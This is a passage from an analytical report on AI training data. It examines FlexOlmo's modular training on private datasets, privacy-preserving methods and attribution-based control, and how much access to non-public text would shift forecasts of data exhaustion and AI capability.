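Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. They contain several alternative modules, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lets different organizations train the modules separately. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it as follows:

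1. They trained a public model of 7 billion parameters on 1T tokens of web text.
2. For each private dataset, they copied some of the model's layers and trained the copy on that data for 50 billion tokens. They kept the rest of the model fixed, so that every module learned to work with the same partner.
3. They gave the router a numerical summary of each dataset, so that it could send suitable tokens to each module.
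4. They joined the public model and the seven new modules without pooling the private data.

FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for any one token. A smaller version with three private modules had an average score of 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with twice as much. The smaller FlexOlmo therefore scored about 7% below the stronger of these two models and slightly above the other.

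The gain over the public model is probably larger than a real developer would get. Most of it came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.1 to 50.7, and code, where it rose from 1.0 to 17.3. The public model was weak at both, while commercial developers already train on plenty of mathematics and code. The "private" datasets were also stand-ins made from available material such as news, Reddit posts and open-access papers.

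An owner can withdraw its data by having its module removed, which requires no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. But a module is a file, so anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it. Withdrawal works only if the owner controls every copy, and the risk of losing that control is what made it reluctant to share the data.

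Modules can also leak data. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and recovered close copies of 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on that dataset. At that rate, close copies of about 70 out of 10,000 patient notes could be recovered. The researchers recommend adding differential privacy for sensitive data, but this would also reduce the model's quality.

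Each FlexOlmo module is as large as a full model, so the system becomes unwieldy as more owners join. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), Danish researchers wanted hospitals and public agencies to be able to run such a model on ordinary hardware. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six of the modules, which cut the total from 33.3 to 10.8 billion parameters and raised the average score slightly, from 45.5 to 47.2.

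| Method | Largest language model | Quality against ordinary training | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Covenant-72B, 72 billion parameters, on public text | Close to a 2023 model of similar size | The coordinator, because updates can reveal some of the data |
| Secure enclave | None named by Trask and Strahm | No loss expected, but slower | The chip's maker |
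| Differential privacy | VaultGemma, 1 billion | About five years behind | Whoever runs the training, who may still see the data |
| Separate modules | FlexOlmo, 37 billion | About 7% lower with all data pooled | Everyone with a copy of the module |

### Attribution-based control

Trask and Strahm want to combine these methods. Their proposal, attribution-based control, would require an AI system to let data owners decide which of its predictions their data supports, and let users decide which sources their answers rely on. A hospital could let cancer researchers use its module but refuse insurers, and a doctor could ask for an answer based only on certain hospitals' records. Owners would be paid each time their data was useful, much as musicians earn royalties. Trask and Strahm want the US government to fund a program, modeled on the one that led to the internet, to build such a system.

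They argue that the technology already exists. Their examples include models divided by source, such as FlexOlmo, and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents in an owner's database while answering. For privacy they rely on enclaves, differential privacy and several kinds of encryption. They call this infrastructure mature and compare its cost to that of HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic.

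The comparison with HTTPS is fair for enclaves at best. VaultGemma lost five years of progress in quality, and HTTPS has no comparable loss. Homomorphic encryption, which Trask and Strahm suggest for combining modules, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is typically thousands of times slower than ordinary arithmetic. That is fast enough for adding up a few updates but far too slow for running a whole large model.

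Keeping each module on its owner's computers would also be slow. FlexOlmo's router chooses modules at each of 32 layers for every token. If each choice needed a 20-millisecond trip across the internet, one token would take 0.64 seconds and a 500-token answer would take over five minutes. Putting all the modules in one data center avoids this delay, but the owners then depend on enclaves to protect their modules.

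Some of the parts are also immature. Apheris, which runs the drug firms' network, had to strengthen and stress-test OpenFold3 before it could run across five companies, according to its *Federated Learning*. Trask and Strahm themselves write that the components still need assembling, and nobody has yet shown a large model that meets both conditions. Their employer is building this kind of infrastructure, according to OpenMined's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control*, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

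### Quality, consent, checking and payment

Developers normally read samples of their data, filter it and remove duplicates, but they can't do this with data they never see. Half of the text in one hospital system's notes was repetition, and a developer would have to rely on each hospital to find such repetition. Project Tapestry asks partners to describe the quality, origin and permitted uses of their data, but these descriptions can be wrong. Good local data may also change a model less than its owners hope. In the Tapestry trial, training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but not how it behaved in open-ended use.

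Keeping data in place doesn't give the people it describes a say in how it is used. Foresight, the English health model, stayed inside the health service's secure system, but family doctors still objected. Attribution-based control lets the data's owner decide, and the owner of work email is the employer. Employees could have as little say under it as they did when Spirit first agreed to sell its records.

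Contributions are easiest to check when the data is public. During the training of Covenant-72B, a program tested whether each participant's update improved predictions on the text assigned to that participant. An update that helped more on other text earned a negative score, since the participant had probably copied someone else's work. A coordinator can't run this test on hospital notes it has never seen. A dishonest participant could train on web pages and claim to have used patient records, or deliberately teach the model something false.

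Paying owners requires measuring how much each one helped. Measuring how much worse the model gets without an owner's data can badly understate that owner's contribution. If two hospitals have similar records, removing either set changes almost nothing, so both hospitals would earn almost nothing, even if removing both sets would ruin the model. Paying by how often the router picks a module avoids this problem, but each owner supplies the summary that the router uses and could exaggerate it to get more work. The drug companies avoid the question of payment because each of them wants the finished model, but an airline's former staff would have little use for a model trained on their emails.

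## What would access change in forecasts of AI capability?

If purchases, new laws or the privacy methods just described gave developers all the text that now lies outside the public web, training sets would catch up with the supply of text perhaps two or three years later than otherwise. That delay would make only a small difference to forecasts that consider only the amount of text. Access could change forecasts about particular jobs or languages much more, because they depend on what the text contains.

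### The 2024 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known forecast of when developers will run out of public text. They fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.0. The largest sets in 2024 held about 10T tokens. At that rate, they would reach 58T in 2026 and about 330T in 2028, which is roughly the effective stock of public text. A second projection uses the scaling law to estimate how much text each training run would need as computing power grows. Together, the two projections give a median date of 2028 for running out, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

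The date depends on how much text developers use per parameter. In the summary of the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that models trained on 5 times as much text per parameter as the scaling law recommends would use up the stock by 2027, and models trained on 100 times as much would use it up by 2025.

Developers can also do the opposite by making the model larger while keeping the text fixed, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. Under the scaling law, this can equal the gain from using up to 100 times more computing power before the benefit levels off. The recommended amount of text grows with the square root of computing power, so 100 times the computing power would normally go with 10 times the text. Undertraining can therefore replace about a tenfold increase in text, though the larger models cost more to run.

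Villalobos and colleagues left non-public text out of their main forecast of when AI developers will run out of human text to train on, because there are legal obstacles to using it and because rival companies hold it. They thought it could delay that date by about a year and a half.

### How many years more data buys

A simple rule produces figures like this one. If training sets start at D tokens and grow g-fold each year, they reach a stock of S tokens after t years, where

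D × gᵗ = S, so t = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(g)

Making the stock n times larger adds ln(n) to the top of the fraction. The gain is

extra years = ln(n) ÷ ln(g)

The time gained from access depends only on how many times larger the stock of data becomes and how fast demand for it grows, not on the starting size of either. Epoch AI's data trends page gives the faster growth rate for demand, 3.7 times a year, which shortens every gain by a third.

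| Size of the new stock | Years gained at 2.4 times a year | Years gained at 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the old | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| A million times | 15.8 | 10.6 |

The last row uses Trask and Strahm's "million times more data" as a literal figure. Even then, the supply would run out in the early 2040s if the amount of text used in training grew 2.4 times a year. Computing power would run short long before that, because under the scaling law, training on a million times more text takes a trillion times more computing power.

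The rule assumes that the stock stays the same size while demand grows. If it also grew by 10% a year, a tenfold increase in the stock would add 3 years instead of 2.6. Uncertainty about demand growth matters more. A tenfold increase adds 3.7 years at the bottom of the 95% interval for growth and 2.1 years at the top.

### Applying the rule to the estimates

The middle estimates for non-public and undigitized text come to about 4,200T tokens. Private messages, email and closed platforms account for 3,700T of this, work chat and documents for 360T, and what people have typed to chatbots for about 100T. Books, recordings, newspapers, archives and scientific papers add only about 60T, and medical notes and private code about 20T.

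The next table adds different parts of this total to the 510T tokens of the indexed web. Both counts are unfiltered, so the comparison assumes the same share of each is useful.

| What developers gain | Text added | Size of the new stock | Years at 2.4 | Years at 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, recordings, archives and papers | 60T | 1.1 times | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A tenth of everything | 420T | 1.8 times | 0.7 | 0.5 |
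| Everything, middle estimates | 4,200T | 9.2 times | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Everything, high estimates | 11,000T | 23 times | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The first row is the cautious case, with a gain of one to two months. It may be too cautious, because edited books are cleaner than web pages. The indexed web has 100T of useful text, so if all 60T were useful, the gain would be about half a year. The last two rows are generous, because they require every company and government to cooperate and count a WhatsApp message as being as useful for training as a web page. The year and a half estimated by Villalobos and colleagues corresponds to a stock 3.7 times as large, or about 1,400T of added text, which is a third of the middle total.

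Other changes could add as much time without anyone's permission. Undertraining would add about as much as the middle total. Using all of the indexed web, instead of the best fifth, would multiply the public supply by five and add 1.8 years.

That second option may be realistic for large models. In the essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) argue that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything that might be useful. They add that strict filtering forces a developer to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger set of lower average quality.

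### What happened to training sets

The forecast rises from 10T in 2024 to 24T in 2025 and 58T in 2026. Alibaba's 36T in April 2025 was ahead of it, but DeepSeek's 33T, the largest set disclosed in 2026, is little more than half the forecast for that year. If the largest set had grown 3.7 times a year from Alibaba's figure, it would have reached 300T around now, about eight times the largest anyone has disclosed.

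Undisclosed datasets may be much larger. Patel and Han write that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained, and they compare a large model to a container ship carrying hundreds of trillions of tokens, though this is an illustration rather than a measurement. Heavy overtraining also doesn't require an enormous dataset if the model is small. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on 33T tokens, about 34 times the recommended amount for its active parameters.

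Capabilities kept improving while disclosed training sets stopped growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as for other models.

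OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, meaning that their base models predicted text about equally well. But o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Reinforcement learning shifted some of the demand for data from text to tasks whose answers software can check. Developers first found these tasks in public mathematics and code. willdepue, whose essay *A Stargate for Data* proposes a huge data collection program, thinks hard tasks are now also running low.

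Comparing spending on data and computing power is another way to test whether data is the main constraint, and by that test it is not yet. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that developers spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. willdepue puts current spending with outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, and describes trillions of dollars going into computing.

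### What the loss record adds

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward, which Raschka used as evidence that pretraining has not stalled. The underlying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare their progress and agree on safety limits.

A model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), so they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further large gains in capability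 between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50%).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the published scores, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

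More text of the same kind does not easily explain the acceleration, because under the scaling law, steady growth in text should produce smaller and smaller improvements.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, a simpler explanation than a sudden discovery. On this account, the model OpenAI trained around March 2026 combined two years of research, and the next models used computing power that had been available before OpenAI had a working method. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. It fits the published scores, as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and steady improvement started with GPT-5.3, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

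The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. It also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and tokens that contain more text are harder to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Anthropic then published its own curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two companies' records are better evidence than one, although their losses are not directly comparable.

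Both records are evidence against pretraining hitting a wall by 2026, the first year of the forecast's 80% interval. They also count against a view that was common in early 2025, when *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining might be hitting a wall. Caputo's other point, that laws can miss gains made by other means if they assume progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, has held up better.

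A larger model, a better algorithm, cleaner text, synthetic text and purchased archives could each have lowered the loss in these curves, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects. The company did not publish the size of its training sets, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power.

The test also covers only code from OpenAI's own software. A model can get much better at predicting code without learning anything about insurance claims or a language with few web pages. Some of the improvement could come from OpenAI's own private work records if it trained on other parts of the same software. The company has not disclosed whether it did.

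### Better data or more data?

Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from other causes directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset, then trained many combinations of the two with the same computing power. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss on a fixed text would have favored datasets that resembled that text.

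Newer datasets let a model reach the same score with 12 times less computing power, and newer recipes let it do so with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better dataset helped old and new recipes alike.

All of this improvement came from public text. In 2019 the dataset was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 it was a much larger crawl, filtered by software trained to recognize text that improves a model. The result supports the view that data drives progress, but it doesn't test the value of private archives. The largest runs also used about five million times less computing power than Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models. If they are right, volume matters more as models grow, which would strengthen the case for acquiring email and documents.

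Patel and Han also see a risk. Filtering can improve a fixed amount of text only so much, and people are not producing another internet's worth of text. If synthetic text cannot enlarge the supply without hurting quality, the main source of pretraining gains will stall. They did not test this, and they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

### Synthetic data as a substitute

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and code. Developers have since used it much more widely, including for almost half of the training text in Arcee's Trinity Large. The German nonprofit LAION compared open pretraining datasets in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*. Nemotron-CC HQ, a mix of real and synthetic text, consistently performed best, ahead of two datasets made of filtered web pages.

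Much synthetic training text consists of web pages that a model rephrased or turned into questions and answers. A rewritten page gives a model another way to learn what the original contains, and can make useful information in a badly written page clearer, but it cannot supply facts the original lacked. Synthetic text can therefore replace some of the volume that non-public archives would add, but not information found only in those archives, such as how a particular hospital's patients fared.

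Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30T tokens of entirely human-made text, which shows that synthetic pretraining text is optional. Nobody has published a comparison at that scale of adding a trillion synthetic tokens versus a trillion tokens of purchased human text.

### Data as a limit

Views on whether data limits AI have changed along with the evidence. While still at OpenAI, Sutskever told Patel that the data situation was "still quite good" (Understanding AI), but he later said that AI had reached "peak data". In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

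The argument from volume is that demand for training text grows exponentially while the supply is nearly fixed. The arithmetic is sound, and the years-gained rule strengthens it, because even generous estimates of private text delay the shortage by only a few years. The main reply is that progress can continue without new text, since developers can repeat text, undertrain models, generate synthetic data or improve the training method. The record since 2024 mostly supports this reply.

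willdepue's argument is about coverage, and the record leaves it mostly untouched. The essay claims that models are worst where public text is scarce, since the knowledge sits inside organizations or in people's heads. The speed of automation would then depend on how fast developers can collect that knowledge. No improvement in learning efficiency replaces information that nobody recorded.

The essay forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. At the price Google paid for Spirit Airlines' email and chat, $800 per million tokens, $100 billion would buy 125T tokens before cleaning. If training datasets grow 2.4 times a year, adding those tokens to the indexed web would sustain that growth for about three more months. Spending on that scale makes sense only if developers are buying something rarer than text, such as tasks, expert judgment and records of difficult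 work.

### Data as an advantage in particular jobs

A related view is that general progress will continue, but data will decide who leads in which field. willdepue argues that computing power is a commodity because every developer buys similar chips, while private data is not. In this view, leading models have been similar because their developers trained them on much the same internet data, and they should diverge as each company collects its own. willdepue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to deliberate data collection.

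This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither company has published what it collected. Mathematics is also an awkward example because its literature is mostly public and a computer can check many answers, so a developer could gain a lead through more practice without better data.

Readers of the essay questioned who would hold the advantage. One argued that large companies with valuable records will refuse to let AI developers keep any of their data, and will change suppliers if they suspect a developer is keeping it. The reader said some publishers that licensed their archives to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 already regret it because they now think the text is worth more. The advantage would then stay with a bank or hospital, which could have a model learn from its records on its own premises. Trask and Strahm also want owners to keep control, but they expect that control to bring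 more data into use.

Epic's Cosmos is the best existing example of such an advantage, but the models trained on it predict medical events and don't make Epic a competitor in general AI.

### Data as nearly irrelevant

The opposite view is that models will soon learn mostly by practice and by improving their own design. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who forecast advanced AI at the AI Futures Project, consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They think this system could most likely build smarter ones, even if developers had agreed to stop improving pretraining, but they are unsure to what extent better pretraining would make further practice more effective.

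Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving. Among reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights and the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on web text.

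If this held for the leading closed models, a complete halt to pretraining gains would cut the speed of progress roughly in half, so a two-year halt would delay progress by about a year. Running out of new text should slow progress less, since better algorithms would still lower the loss. Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over, particularly if a company that could no longer improve pretraining put all its effort into the other stages.

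*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the rest from more computing power and more spending on data.

Pachocki's post on how to measure progress contains the main counterargument. He argues that the many techniques that make models useful mostly harness abilities that come from predicting a very large body of data. If so, practice needs a strong pretrained model to start from. GPT-4o and o3 fit both views, since practice added a great deal at the same level of pretraining, but only after that pretraining was done.

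Practice also requires a way to score each attempt, and scoring is often hard outside mathematics and code. Another of willdepue's readers suggested using simulations to generate new data, but noted that scientists can't simulate a cell accurately until they understand it.

Better algorithms could weaken this objection. The same reader mentioned that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single shock, so models may need huge amounts of data because of their design. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that automated researchers could improve datasets by trial and error, training on different data and checking the results. AI might then get more out of existing text and need less of what companies keep private.

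### Which forecasts depend most on access

Forecasts of office automation depend on non-public data more than forecasts of general ability do. willdepue claims that models would be as good at accounting, many medical tasks and legal advice as at programming if developers had equally good data for them. For programming, developers had public code, public discussions of errors and tests that run automatically, while most accounting files are private. A lack of variety in the data is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of quantity. But at Spirit's price, the $7 billion that developers spend on data each year would buy 700 collections, enough to include companies in most industries.

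The forecast changes if models can learn a company's procedures while working there. Developers would then need permission for their models to work inside the company, but would not need to buy its archive. Forecasters who agree about how fast models are improving could still disagree by years about when models will be able to do accounting, because they disagree about whether models can learn this way. No developer has published a test that would settle that question.

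Forecasts for medicine probably depend on access most of all. A model can't practice on patients, and the outcomes it needs to learn from take years to appear. Epic's coded records are only just enough for a model of about 4 billion parameters. Adding England's 57 million patients would increase the number of people by a fifth, with much less detail about each. Doctors' notes would help more, since they hold perhaps 3T tokens for 300 million Americans, roughly ten times as much text as the coded records. A forecast that AI will predict illnesses far better than doctors within a few years therefore depends on someone granting access to records like these, unlike a forecast that AI will get better at explaining textbook medicine.

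For languages with little text online, a small archive can make a large difference. A hypothetical language might have 1 billion tokens on the web and another 5 billion in unscanned books and unpublished recordings. By the scaling law described earlier, adding those 5 billion tokens would remove about 39% of the part of the loss that data can reduce, compared with about 3% from adding the world's books, recordings, archives and papers to the whole indexed web. At the prices given earlier, converting the 5 billion tokens would cost roughly $1 million if workers could cut the books apart and feed the pages through scanners, and $19 million if they had to scan everything by hand. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because models transfer some of what they learn from other languages, as the weak effect of Norwegian books on Mistral suggests.

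Access to private data would change the gap between companies less than the amount of text they hold suggests. If Google could train on everything in Gmail, its scanned books and the speech on YouTube, it would have about 1.8 times as much text as the indexed web alone. That is a lead of eight months if training datasets grow 2.4 times a year. Few companies could gain more from volume. A company with exclusive records of one kind of work could keep its lead in that work for much longer, because competitors couldn't buy anything similar.

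willdepue worries that China could collect data on a national scale and improve its economy and science faster than the United States. WeChat's messages would add perhaps 180T tokens, worth about four months, if Tencent has kept them. A government that could order hospitals, factories and ministries to pool their records would gain more from their contents. So far, China's data exchanges have not achieved such pooling.
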